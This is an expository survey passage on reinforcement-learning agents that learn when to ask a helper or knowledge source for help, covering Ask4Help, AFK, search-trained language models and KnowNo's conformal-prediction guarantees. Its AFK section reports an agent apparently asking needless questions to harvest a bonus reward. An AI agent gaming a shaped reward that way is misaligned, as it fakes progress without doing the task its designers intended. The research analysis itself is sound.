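People differ in how much failure they will tolerate, and a policy trained with one set of penalties suits only one kind of user. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the policy with penalties for failure ranging from 1 to 30. They drew a penalty at random for each episode and gave the policy a 12-number code that identified it. After training, the user can make the same policy ask more or less often by choosing a different code. At a penalty of 30, the 17 steps of help are worth having if they lower the chance of failure by 4 percentage points. At a penalty of 1, even a single step of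 help lowers the reward more than failing does, so a policy that maximised its reward would never ask.

This lets the user adjust only the penalty for failure relative to the penalty for help as a whole. The penalty for the first request stays at 100 times the penalty for each further step. A user who doesn't mind interruptions but wants them to be short can't express that preference without retraining the policy.

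### Results on two tasks

In object navigation, the robot has to find an object of a given kind, such as an apple, and stop within 1 metre of it with the object in view. The expert is a program that computes the shortest path from the simulator's map. In homes that neither network had seen in training, EmbCLIP succeeded in 52% of tasks alone and 86% with Ask4Help. The expert took 11% to 13% of the steps, depending on the evaluation.

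The version with the adjustable penalty exceeded 92% success when the expert took 17% of the steps. A policy that handed over control at random exceeded 90% only when the expert took 41% of the steps. Singh and colleagues also tested a rule from Chi and colleagues (2020), under which the agent asks for help when its two most probable actions are almost equally probable. Ask4Help did better than this rule at every level of help. When the expert was available for at most 20 steps per task, Ask4Help succeeded 70% of the time and the rule 61%. Although that limit was above the average of 17 expert steps per task, it lowered Ask4Help's success rate by 16 points, which suggests that some tasks need far more help than the average.

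The expert's share of steps makes its help look smaller than it is. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced EmbCLIP with an agent that moved at random. The policy then gave the expert 99% of the steps, or 27 actions per task. With EmbCLIP, the expert took 17 actions, a little over a third fewer, but its share was only 12%, mainly because EmbCLIP wandered for an average of 157 steps. The comparison isn't exact, because the random agent succeeded in only 76% of tasks, but someone who pays for an expert's time should count the expert's actions as well as its share of steps.

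Room rearrangement is a harder task, in which the robot sees the room as it is and as it should be, and has to put the objects back. EmbCLIP failed at this so often that the policy learned very little from a penalty for failure, so Singh and colleagues replaced that penalty with the task's own reward, which measures progress. They also set the penalty for the first request at 0.5 and for each expert step at 0.02.

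| Who chooses the next action | Expert's share of steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 0% | 6.9% |
| Expert at random steps | 40% | 77.5% |
| Expert when the top two actions are close | 48% | 81.4% |
| Ask4Help policy | 39% | 90.4% |
| Expert when the top two actions are close, looser threshold | 63% | 89.9% |
| Expert at random steps | 70% | 89.6% |
| Expert only | 100% | 92.8% |

Handing a random 40% of the steps to the expert adds 71 points to the agent's success rate. Learning when to hand over adds another 13 points with about the same amount of help. Most of the improvement comes from having an expert that can do the task. Because the agent fails 93% of the time on its own, the arrangement is more like sharing the job with the expert than having the expert correct occasional mistakes.

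### Who ends the expert's turn

The Ask4Help policy chooses between "Agent" and "Expert" at every step, and choosing "Expert" covers only the next action, so the policy can take control back after a single step. The expert can neither prolong its turn nor cut it short. It can only end the whole task, by declaring that it has found the object. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced YRC-Bench, contradicts the Ask4Help paper on this point. It includes Ask4Help among systems whose agents can only yield control, and presents the ability to request control back as new.

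However, the policy often has little reason to take back control. After the first request, each further expert step carries a penalty of 0.01, while failure carries a penalty of 10. Taking back control therefore improves the expected reward only if it raises the chance of failure by less than a tenth of a percentage point for each expert step saved. Singh and colleagues report how many steps the expert took but not how many separate turns these made up, so it is unclear how often the policy took back control.

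### People and faulty experts

It is odd for a robot to ask for help from a program that knows the shortest path, because that program could do the whole task by itself. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and tested the trained policy with other experts on 131 tasks. Eleven people from their research organisation took the expert's place, each for 10 to 15 tasks. The researchers also made the program unreliable by replacing some of its actions with random ones.

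| Expert | Expert's share of steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55.7% |
| Shortest-path program | 11.1% | 87.7% |
| Program, 40% of actions random | 12.0% | 80.2% |
| Program, 80% of actions random | 19.9% | 61.8% |
| People | 12.3% | 81.6% |

The policy worked well with people even though it had trained only with the perfect program. Many of the people's failures came from misjudging the rule for stopping, when they ended the task with the object in sight but more than a metre away. Besides the view from the robot's camera, their screen showed the home from above, which a remote helper in a real home might not be able to see.

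The policy used the worst expert almost twice as much as the best one, although the inequality implies that a less reliable expert should get fewer requests. Its only input is the agent's hidden state, so the policy asks again when bad help leaves the agent lost. The extra requests did no obvious harm, since even the worst expert raised success by 6 points, but a helper that did worse than the agent would presumably get just as many. Random errors are also fairly mild because the next good action can undo a bad one, whereas someone who wrongly believes that the mug is in the bedroom will give bad directions all the way there.

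Since the agent is frozen, it learns nothing from the expert. It can repeatedly ask the same person for help at the same spot, which Singh and colleagues admit would be frustrating.

### Asking when value estimates disagree

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) uses a different signal, the agent's own uncertainty, to decide when to ask. While it is still learning, the agent can ask a demonstrator for a limited number of suggested actions, one per request. Its network has several output layers, or heads, that each estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward that will follow action *a* in state *s*. The heads start out different and converge as the agent gains experience, so their estimates differ most in unfamiliar states. The agent computes the variance of the estimates for each action, averages it over the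 actions, and asks if the result exceeds a threshold, which was 0.11 in a small grid world. With three heads, estimates of 0, 0.5 and 1 for every action would give a variance of 0.17, so the agent would ask, while estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would give 0.06, so it would act alone. In the grid world and the video game Pong, this agent did better than agents that got no advice or asked at random. It also beat an older method that gives advice where, by the demonstrator's estimates, the choice of action matters most. The agent needs no access to the demonstrator's reasoning, but the method assumes that the demonstrator is much better than chance.

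The threshold is a weak point. Liu and colleagues note that the size of the value estimates depends on the task, so a designer has to find a suitable threshold by experiment. If every reward in a game were ten times larger, the variance would be a hundred times larger. Their system, *Ask-AC*, learns when to ask instead of using a threshold. A classifier chooses between asking and acting, and learns from the reward as if the advisor were part of the environment. After each answer, the agent trains on the advisor's action, and the classifier trains not to ask in that state again.

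On its own, this would gradually stop the agent from asking, even after the environment changed and its knowledge became outdated. *Ask-AC* therefore also looks for states where the reward that followed was far from the agent's prediction, and trains the classifier to ask there. It selects about 1% of recent states when prediction errors are steady, and its formula gives about 5% right after the errors jump tenfold.

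Averaged over eight tasks and two learning algorithms, *Ask-AC* needed a fifth as many training steps as the same algorithms without an advisor. It asked 11.5 times for every 100 answers that a constantly supervised agent received. When Liu and colleagues removed the ability to ask, the agents still performed well, so they had learned from the help. Without help, Ask4Help's frozen agent would fall back to 52%. Liu and colleagues also paid ten people to act as advisors. All ten helped the agent learn, but their concentration faded, and some gave wrong answers late in the training.

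In another variation, Sahir and Das (2022, *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) had the student build a model of its teacher and ask for advice only when both the student and the model were uncertain. They report that this may improve learning in several Atari games.

### Asking when the agent is stuck for good

A robot arm that has pushed an object off the table can't continue, however confident it is. Normally someone has to watch the training and put the object back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to detect such irreversible states themselves. A classifier estimates the probability that the agent can still return to where it started, and the agent requests a reset when this falls below 0.5. The person restores the scene but doesn't choose any of the agent's actions. In the inequality, the agent's own chance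 of success *p* is zero in such a state, so almost any helper is worth calling.

The person also labels states as reversible or irreversible to train the classifier. This takes little work because every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too. The person checks the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and repeats this until they find it. For 25,000 steps, about 15 checks are enough. The agent learns to avoid irreversible states because it receives less reward in them than the worst ordinary reward.

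On two simulated tasks, placing a mug and inserting a peg, agents trained with 80 and 124 resets, roughly one every 25,000 steps. Previous methods needed up to 15 times as many. Each task still needed between 1,000 and 9,000 labels. The method is weakest when dangerous states appear late in training, because the classifier may mistake an unfamiliar irreversible state for a reversible one, leaving the agent stuck without asking for help.

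### Asking whether the target is in view

In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) gave an agent an extra action that lets it ask whether the target object is in view. In the main version, the answer is an image mask marking the pixels where the target appears, so it also shows the target's location. The agent still has to search and move by itself. A plain yes or no was much less useful. In familiar kitchens with familiar objects, an agent that received only yes-or-no answers succeeded in 32.8% of tasks, slightly less than the 35.2% of an agent with no help. It did better than the unaided agent in unfamiliar settings.

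The study's most useful result concerns absent helpers. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with a teacher present in all, some or none of the episodes, then tested them with and without the teacher.

| Teacher present in training | Familiar setting: teacher present | Familiar setting: teacher absent | New kitchen and object: teacher present | New kitchen and object: teacher absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
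| Never | – | 35.2% | – | 11.9% |
| Always | 70.9% | 4.8% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| 75% of episodes | 72.1% | 33.9% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 25% of episodes | 51.6% | 40.6% | 6.6% | 7.9% |

An agent trained with a teacher always present was almost helpless without one, a stronger dependence than in Li and colleagues' film-question program. Training with an occasional teacher solved this problem in familiar settings. But in new kitchens with new objects, agents trained this way did worse than the one that had never had help, even when the teacher was there. These agents could see whether the teacher was present, so the experiment provides little evidence about helpers whose availability is hidden.

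### What training with the helper provides

All these agents train with a helper, but the helper contributes something different to each. The Ask4Help policy is trained on what happens after it hands over control, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of the expert's skill. But because what it learns depends on that skill, it can't adjust to a worse expert. Da Silva and colleagues' agent gets better experience to learn from, though its signal for asking depends only on its own estimates. Xie and colleagues' agent needs the person's labels to recognise trouble, and Zhang and colleagues' agent has to learn what the mask means.

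In most of these experiments the helper is a program, which leaves out much of what makes human help burdensome or unreliable. The simulation waits for the answer, but a moving robot may not be able to, so Liu and colleagues restrict *Ask-AC* to tasks that allow a delay. A person called in halfway through a task must also work out what the robot has been doing. Ask4Help's penalty for the first request is a guess at that effort, which no one measured. Xie and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested without human helpers, and the two studies that did use people kept them at a screen with nothing else to do.

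The numbers are also dated. EmbCLIP's 52% was close to the best result in object navigation in 2022, and an expert would help a stronger agent less. More recent work keeps the idea of learning when to ask but changes the agent or the training. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025), which cites Ask4Help, applies reinforcement learning to large multimodal models, while Danesh and colleagues still hand control to an expert but train without one.

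## Asking for Knowledge: agents that learn what to ask a knowledge source

Ask4Help's policy only has to pick the right moment, because the expert does the rest. A knowledge source can't take over the task. The agent has to work out which fact it lacks, put the question into words and then use the answer by itself. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Asking for Knowledge*, trained an agent, AFK, to do this. (They are a different group from the makers of *Ask-AC*.)

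AFK's knowledge source is a table of questions and answers that the simulator fills in for each episode. Every question has three slots: a function word (such as "what's" or "where's"), an adjective and a noun. If a query matches an entry, the source returns the answer; otherwise it returns "I don't know". The table holds far more than the task requires, so an agent looking for Mary's toy can also ask about Tim's toy and get an equally good answer. The researchers designed it this way because search engines also return results whether or not they suit the searcher's purpose.

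### Looking for Mary's toy

The first of two test environments, Q-BabyAI, is a grid world where the agent has seven physical actions and sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. In the task Object in Box, a room contains two suitcases with a toy in each, and the instruction is to find Mary's toy. Opening either suitcase ends the episode, and the agent earns a reward only if it opens the right one. It doesn't know which toy is Mary's, and it can't memorise the answer because the simulator shuffles names, colours and positions each episode.

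In an example that Liu and colleagues illustrate, the agent needs three questions:

1. "What's Mary's toy" returns "Mary's toy is a blue ball".
2. "Where's blue ball" returns "Blue ball is in Jack's suitcase".
3. "What's Jack's suitcase" returns "Jack's suitcase is a grey box".

The agent can now go to the grey box. It couldn't have asked the second question first, because the words "blue ball" come from the first answer.

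Learning what to ask is hard for three reasons, and AFK has a mechanism to address each. Irrelevant answers can confuse the agent, there are very many possible questions, and the reward for a good question comes late.

To filter out irrelevant answers, the notebook sorts answers into groups, and the agent reads only the group that contains the instruction. Each episode starts with one group, which contains only the instruction. When an answer arrives, the program compares its text with every entry and merges the answer with each group that contains a close enough match. If nothing matches, the answer starts a new group. In the example, the first answer joins the instruction's group because it mentions Mary's toy, the second because it mentions the blue ball, and the third because it mentions Jack's suitcase. An answer that looks irrelevant at first can still join this group later if another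 answer links it to the instruction.

The pointer reduces the number of possible questions. Q-BabyAI has 2 function words, 22 adjectives and 24 nouns, which make 1,056 combinations, and most of them return "I don't know". The pointer allows only adjectives and nouns that appear in the instruction's group. It scores these words against the agent's current situation and turns the scores into probabilities, and every other word gets a probability of zero. At first, the agent can ask about little except Mary's toy, but each relevant answer adds new words. In a conference talk, Liu and colleagues show an episode with a wasted question about a yellow star, which the pointer would rule out because the star appears in neither the instruction nor the answers.

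The third device is a bonus, because no answer earns a reward by itself. The agent has to ask all three questions, understand the answers and open the right suitcase before it learns that asking was worthwhile. AFK therefore trains on the reward

*r* = *r*<sub>env</sub> + *b*,

where *r*<sub>env</sub> is the task's own reward and *b* is 0.1 whenever an answer adds a new entry to the instruction's group, and 0 otherwise. The three questions about Mary's toy earn 0.3 in total, and repeating one of them earns nothing.

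### Results in the grid world

Q-BabyAI has three other basic tasks. In Danger, the agent must reach a green square, but stepping on a tile of a certain colour ends the episode, and it can learn that colour only by asking the knowledge source. In Go to Favorite, it looks for someone's favourite toy in nine rooms, and in Open Door it has to find which of three keys fits. The agent can solve the last two by trying everything, so questions only save time. Level 2 tasks combine two basic tasks, level 3 tasks combine three, and the level 4 task combines all four.

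Liu and colleagues compared AFK with two other agents, one that couldn't ask questions and one that could but had none of AFK's three devices. They trained each agent five times.

| Task | No queries | Plain query agent | AFK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in Box | 50.5% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Danger | 68.3% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Go to Favorite | 98.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Open Door | 99.7% | 85.3% | 100% |
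| Object in Box + Danger | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.3% |
| Object in Box + Go to Favorite | 0.1% | 0.6% | 94.3% |
| Object in Box + Open Door | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Danger + Go to Favorite | 0.4% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Danger + Open Door | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Go to Favorite + Open Door | 84.1% | 94.0% | 98.7% |

Guessing between two suitcases would succeed 50% of the time, so the ability to ask did not help the plain query agent. AFK was faster on the two tasks that agents can solve by searching. It reached the favourite toy in 16.8 steps instead of 30.2 and opened the door in 20.6 instead of 26.2. The plain query agent took 26.7 and 36.8 steps.

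The last row of the table is doubtful. An appendix to the same paper gives the two weaker agents 10.8% and 10.2% on this task, while AFK's score is the same in both places. AFK leads by 5 points in the table and by almost 90 in the appendix.

AFK failed completely on Danger + Open Door, even though this pair needs only two useful questions, fewer than any other pair, which shows that asking isn't the only obstacle. On the four level 3 tasks, AFK's success rates were 0.0%, 0.15%, 2.1% and 4.8%, and the agent without queries reached 4.3% on the last task. On level 4, all three agents scored zero. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' complexity and to how rarely the agent earns any reward.

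They also removed AFK's devices one at a time and tested the agent on five tasks. The complete agent had a mean success rate of 99.8%, which fell to 76.4% without the notebook, 87.9% without the pointer and 74.1% without the bonus. The effect varied widely by task. On Go to Favorite, every version scored above 99%, while on Object in Box, removing any one device left the agent doing no better than guessing. Oddly, the version without the pointer scored 49.4% on Object in Box but 90.5% on the harder task that combines it with Open Door. The agents were trained longer on harder tasks, which may explain the difference.

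Liu and colleagues tested whether AFK had learned to ask in general by giving it pairs of tasks it had never seen together. An agent trained on two other pairs succeeded in 22.1% of episodes of Object in Box + Danger, and another succeeded in 35.6% of Danger + Go to Favorite. These rates are well below the 90.3% and 100% that AFK reached when it trained on those pairs, but above those of the plain query agent, which scored almost zero even after training on them. AFK also asked more questions when the pair was new. On Object in Box + Danger, after training on the pair, it usually asked exactly the four questions it needed.

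Most of AFK's questions were useful. On Danger + Go to Favorite, it asked 98.9% of the helpful questions and almost no needless ones. On Go to Favorite + Open Door, it asked only 56% of the helpful questions but still succeeded 98.7% of the time, because it could find the remaining information by looking around.

### Why the plain query agent stops asking

By the end of training, the plain query agent asks no questions in any task. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the ability to ask gives the agent many more actions to choose from, and nothing helps it benefit from the answers. The agent is therefore unlikely to come across an episode in which asking leads to success.

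Object in Box shows how unlikely this is. An agent that picks words at random has about one chance in a thousand of asking any particular question, and it needs three particular questions to identify the suitcase. Even then, it gains nothing unless it understands the answers. If it opens a suitcase at random, it earns the reward half the time. Each question also delays the reward by a step, which lowers the reward's value to the agent by 1%, so asking a question whose answer it can't use slightly lowers its expected reward. Training can therefore make the agent less and less likely to ask before it has seen any benefit from asking. The experiment without the bonus supports this account. Even with the notebook and the pointer, the agent scored only 49.8% on the task, about what it would get by guessing.

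### Asking questions to collect the bonus

The second environment, Q-TextWorld, is a text-based cooking game. The agent has to find one or two ingredients, which may be inside a fridge or an oven. In the harder versions it also has to chop, slice or dice them, and cutting one the wrong way ends the game. The agent asks a character named Charlie where the ingredients are and how to cut them.

| Task | No queries | Plain query agent | AFK |
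|---|---|---|---|
| Find one ingredient | 75.1% | 73.5% | 85.1% |
| Find two ingredients | 24.0% | 13.7% | 61.9% |
| Find and cut one | 24.6% | 22.9% | 43.5% |
| Find and cut two | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agent without queries finds a single ingredient about 75% of the time. If it then guessed among three cuts, it would succeed in 25% of games, which is almost exactly its score. AFK does better than guessing, but its results on this task varied widely between training runs. Its lead in this environment may not come only from asking, because the words in the notebook also limit its physical actions, leaving it fewer possible wrong moves than the other agents.

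On the hardest task, AFK's training reward rose although it never finished a game. That reward is the sum of the task's reward and the bonus, so all of it must have come from the bonus. Liu and colleagues suspect that AFK was asking more questions than it needed to collect more of the bonus. A kitchen contains many objects, and each relevant answer adds new words to the notebook. AFK can use those words to ask more questions that also count as relevant.

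A rough calculation shows why this could be attractive to the agent. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 here as well. Finding and cutting two ingredients takes about five physical actions and four questions, and this agent values a reward 10% less for each step of delay. At the start of the game, a reward of 1 on the ninth step is then worth 0.43, while the bonuses for six new facts in a row are worth 0.47. The agent can do both, but it can collect the bonuses without risking a wrong cut. The only penalty for a needless question is the step it uses. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents in complex environments need a better way to reward questions.

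### A source that is always right

The table contains no false answers and always returns a reply immediately. The helper's chance of success, *e* in the inequality *e* − *c* > *p*, therefore depends only on the agent's question. The agent doesn't have to estimate the helper's skill or attention, and "I don't know" always means that the table has no matching entry.

A person would make some of this easier. Someone who hears "where's the toy?" can ask whose toy, or guess from the context, whereas the table's "I don't know" doesn't show the agent which word was wrong. But people also make mistakes, and AFK has no way to handle them. If someone named the wrong suitcase for the blue ball, the notebook would add this to the instruction's group, and the agent would earn the same bonus as for a true answer. If the person later corrected the mistake, the notebook would keep both statements. The bonus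 also relies on the source always giving the same answer in the same words. If a person phrased a fact differently the second time, the notebook would gain a new entry, and the agent could earn another bonus for repeating a question.

### Training language models to search

When AFK was published, agents learned to ask from scratch in small artificial worlds. Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models, which can already write a sensible question, to search large collections of text. *Search-R1* (2025) is the standard method. The model reasons in text until it writes a search query, a program adds the retrieved passages to the text, and the model continues. It can search several times before it answers. The only reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Many of the test questions, like the search for Mary's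 toy, require a first search to find a name that the second one needs.

Models that can write their own queries largely don't need the pointer, though a well-written query can still be a poor one. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined a model with 3 billion parameters trained on final answers alone. In 23.36% of its runs, it failed to search, repeated a query or sent an invalid one. Small models still struggle with follow-up questions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters. In the runs they inspected, its most common remaining fault was failing to find the fact that links one step to the next, though they didn't count how often this happened.

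These systems generally have no notebook to filter out irrelevant answers, so the passages go straight into the model's context and the model has to pick out what is relevant as it reads. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) adds a kind of filter, a page-reading tool that uses a second model to extract the parts relevant to the query.

A search engine also has no equivalent of AFK's "I don't know" reply, and returns its best matches even if the answer isn't in the collection. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that a widely used copy of Wikipedia lacked the evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. A model trained by the *Search-R1* method still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. For 866 of them, it was right in some attempts and wrong in others, so training rewarded the searches made in the correct attempts,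 even though those answers may have been lucky guesses from memory. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, more than changing the training algorithm did.

The delayed reward has proved the hardest of AFK's three difficulties to overcome. Many search agents learn by attempting each question several times and comparing each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, the agent has no difference to learn from. Jayadas and colleagues used groups of five, and early in training their model gave an exactly correct answer in under 5% of attempts. If the attempts were independent and the questions equally hard, almost 80% of groups would contain no correct answer.

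Jayadas and colleagues compared the exact-match reward with two that give partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. After up to 180 training steps, the exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions, with an average accuracy of 27.1%, compared with 30.5% and 30.7% for the other two. In one repetition, the exact-match agent largely caught up when it was trained for longer. The team didn't record how often whole groups scored the same, so their explanation is unconfirmed.

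The exact-match agent kept searching, whereas the plain query agent, AFK's rival, stopped asking. In the longest repetition, the exact-match agent began with more than six searches per question and still made 6.2 at the end, while an agent with partial credit had cut its searches to 3.4. On the harder questions, 22.8% of the exact-match agents' attempts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the other two. A language model already searches when training begins, so a weak reward can leave it searching too long.

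Several groups have tried rewarding searches, as AFK's bonus does. Wang and colleagues split training into two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward of 1 if the text it retrieves contains the correct answer. In the second, it earns a reward only for its final answer. The share of faulty runs fell from 23.36% to 6.96%. The first-stage reward is harder to exploit than AFK's bonus because further searches earn nothing once the answer has been retrieved, but the designer must know the correct answer in advance.

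Zhao and colleagues found weaker support for rewarding individual steps. They compared *Search-R1* with three methods that try to give each search its own share of the credit, and the simpler *Search-R1* had the highest average accuracy in three of five settings. One of the three, IGPO, rewards a search according to how much it raises the model's estimated probability of the correct answer. With one 8-billion-parameter model, IGPO was about as accurate as *Search-R1* (49.1% compared with 49.5%) but used 3.0 searches per question instead of 1.7. With an older model that had not been trained to follow instructions, IGPO reached only 29.7%, compared with 45.5% for *Search-R1*. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's probability estimates were mostly noise.

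*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which trains a model to search with images as well as text, found both of the faults seen in the AFK study. When the only signal about searching was a penalty for using a tool, the model became "tool-shy" and searched too little on questions that required outside knowledge. Another version, which received frequent rewards for the search process, searched on nearly every question, whether or not it needed to.

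Designers have responded by making the penalty depend on the circumstances. In *Scaling the Horizon*, the agent incurs a penalty only after a set number of search rounds. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes searches only when the model's answer is completely correct and, if the question requires searching, only those beyond the minimum needed. A model that is still getting a question wrong therefore has no incentive to search less, a habit that made the plain query agent fail.

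## KnowNo: deciding when to ask with conformal prediction

An agent that learns from rewards when to ask may ask too little or too much, and its designer can't tell in advance how often it will succeed. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know", a method for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. KnowNo lets the user set the success rate, for example at 85%.

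KnowNo works with a planner in which a large language model proposes the next steps of a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier planner of this kind, SayCan, which combines the model's score for each skill with an estimate of whether the skill would succeed in the robot's current surroundings. SayCan doesn't ask for clarification, and its successor, Inner Monologue, needs elaborate prompting to do so. KnowNo adds a statistical rule for deciding when to ask, without changing the language model.

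### Two bowls and one microwave

In Ren and colleagues' main example, a robot stands at a kitchen counter that holds a metal bowl and a plastic bowl, and a person tells it to place "the bowl" in the microwave. The robot then goes through four stages:

1. The language model reads a text description of the scene, the instruction and some examples from other scenes, and writes four possible next steps. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
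2. The model reads the five options as a multiple-choice question that it must answer with a single letter. The program records the probability that the model gives to each letter.
3. The program discards every option whose probability is below a cut-off. The remaining options form the prediction set.
4. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it presents the set to the person, who chooses.

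Here the model gives 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and 0.41 to putting the metal bowl there. Putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin gets 0.08, and putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin gets 0.03. The cut-off is 0.21, so both microwave options remain, and the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" The person wants the plastic one.

The multiple-choice format lets KnowNo score a single letter for each option instead of a whole sentence, which avoids two problems. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive words, so a longer sentence usually scores lower even if the plan is just as good. The model may also give different probabilities to two wordings of the same plan, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it". When Ren and colleagues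 scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help more often in all three of their simulated settings. In the setting where the options varied most in length, requests rose from 79% of cases to 100%, and the average prediction set grew from 2.17 to 4.06 of the five options.

### Calculating the cut-off

A designer could choose the cut-off by feel, but 0.21 means one thing for a cautious model and another for an overconfident one. Conformal prediction calculates it from a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled examples from the same distribution of situations that the robot will meet in use. Someone marks the correct option in each example. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the model gives to option *y* in situation *x*. The score of example *i*, whose correct option is *y*<sub>i</sub>, is

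*s*<sub>i</sub> = 1 − *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>).

A high score means that the model gave the correct option a low probability. The program sorts the *N* scores and takes the *k*-th smallest as its threshold *q*, where

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉.

Here *ε* is the error rate that the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, the prediction set contains every option with 1 − *f*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q*, meaning every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. The cut-off of 0.21 in the bowl example therefore corresponds to *q* = 0.79.

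With 19 examples and an error rate of 10%, *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose the three largest scores are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.93. The threshold is then 0.79, and the probability cut-off is again 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. Only the example with a score of 0.93 would have lost its correct option, because the model had given that option a probability of 0.07.

The calculation needs at least nine examples for a 10% error rate. With eight, the formula gives *k* = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the planner has to keep every option and always asks.

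### Why the correct option is usually in the set

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability: if someone shuffled the *N* calibration cases together with the new case, every order would be equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard argument, which is simplest when no two scores are equal:

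1. The prediction set contains the new case's correct option exactly when that option's score is at most *q*, the *k*-th smallest calibration score.
2. Line up all *N* + 1 scores, including the new one, from smallest to largest. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to occupy each of the *N* + 1 places.
3. The new score is below the *k*-th smallest calibration score exactly when it occupies one of the first *k* places, which has probability *k*/(*N* + 1).
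4. Since *k* is at least (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), this probability is at least 1 − *ε*.

With 19 calibration scores, the new score has 20 possible places, and the set contains the correct option in 18 of them, or 90%. The formula uses *N* + 1 because 90% of 19 is 17.1, and using the 17th smallest score would give a probability of only 17/20, or 85%. If no scores are tied, the probability can't exceed 1 − *ε* by more than 1/(*N* + 1), so a large calibration set gives almost exactly the rate that the user chose.

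Statisticians call this probability "coverage". The proof doesn't assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. If they were random noise, the correct options in the calibration set would often score badly, the cut-off would fall, and the sets would grow until they contained the correct option often enough. With a bad model, the user therefore has to answer more questions, but coverage doesn't fall.

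With the person's help, the robot completes the task whenever the set contains the correct option. If that is the only option in the set, the robot carries it out. If there are others, the person picks the correct one. When the correct option is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the missing action. Coverage guarantees that the set omits the correct option with probability at most *ε*, so the robot fails with probability at most *ε*.

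### The guarantee for a single calibration set

The 90% in the worked example is an average over new cases and over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. But the designer collects only one set and uses its threshold for every later task. If those 19 examples happened to be easy, the threshold is too strict, and the robot will be wrong too often for as long as it uses that threshold.

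It is possible to calculate how often this happens. The 18th smallest score gives coverage below 80% exactly when at least 18 of the 19 scores come from the easiest 80% of cases. The probability of that is

19 × 0.8<sup>18</sup> × 0.2 + 0.8<sup>19</sup> ≈ 0.08.

So about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%, although the average over all sets is 90%. In general, coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters *N* + 1 − *v* and *v*, where *v* is (*N* + 1)*ε* rounded down. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while its lower tail gives the chance of drawing a calibration set with low coverage. The distribution is exact when there are no ties, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that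 it is otherwise a lower bound.

Ren and colleagues guard against an unlucky calibration set by calibrating with a stricter error rate than the user asked for. With *N* = 400 examples, they choose the rate to guarantee that coverage reaches the user's target for at least 99% of possible calibration sets (*δ* = 0.01). For a target of 85%, the Beta distribution gives *v* = 44, so the threshold is the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st that the basic formula would use. Average coverage is then about 89%, four points above the target, which means larger prediction sets and more questions.

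Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples for most purposes, which keeps coverage between about 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

### Tasks with several steps

Sorting three objects takes several decisions, and the proof doesn't apply to each one separately. The robot's first action affects what it sees at the second step, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Errors also accumulate. If each of three steps had 75% coverage and the steps were independent, all three sets would contain the correct action 42% of the time.

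Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one example and score it by its least confident correct step:

*s* = 1 − the smallest value of *f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *y*<sub>t</sub>) over the steps *t*.

If the model gives the three correct actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.70, the score of the sequence is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. KnowNo then calculates the threshold from the sequence scores in the usual way.

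During a task, the robot can't compute this score because it hasn't seen the later steps, but it can apply the same cut-off at each step. The lowest of several probabilities is above the cut-off exactly when all of them are, so if the correct sequence's score is above the cut-off, each correct action is in the set for its step. The guarantee therefore covers the entire task.

The proof holds even though the calibration sequences only describe tasks in which every earlier action was correct, and a robot that had made a mistake would be in situations unlike them. As long as each prediction set contains the correct action, the robot takes it, either alone or with the person's help, and stays in situations like those in the calibration set. The first time a prediction set lacks the correct action, the task counts as a failure, so later steps don't affect the proof.

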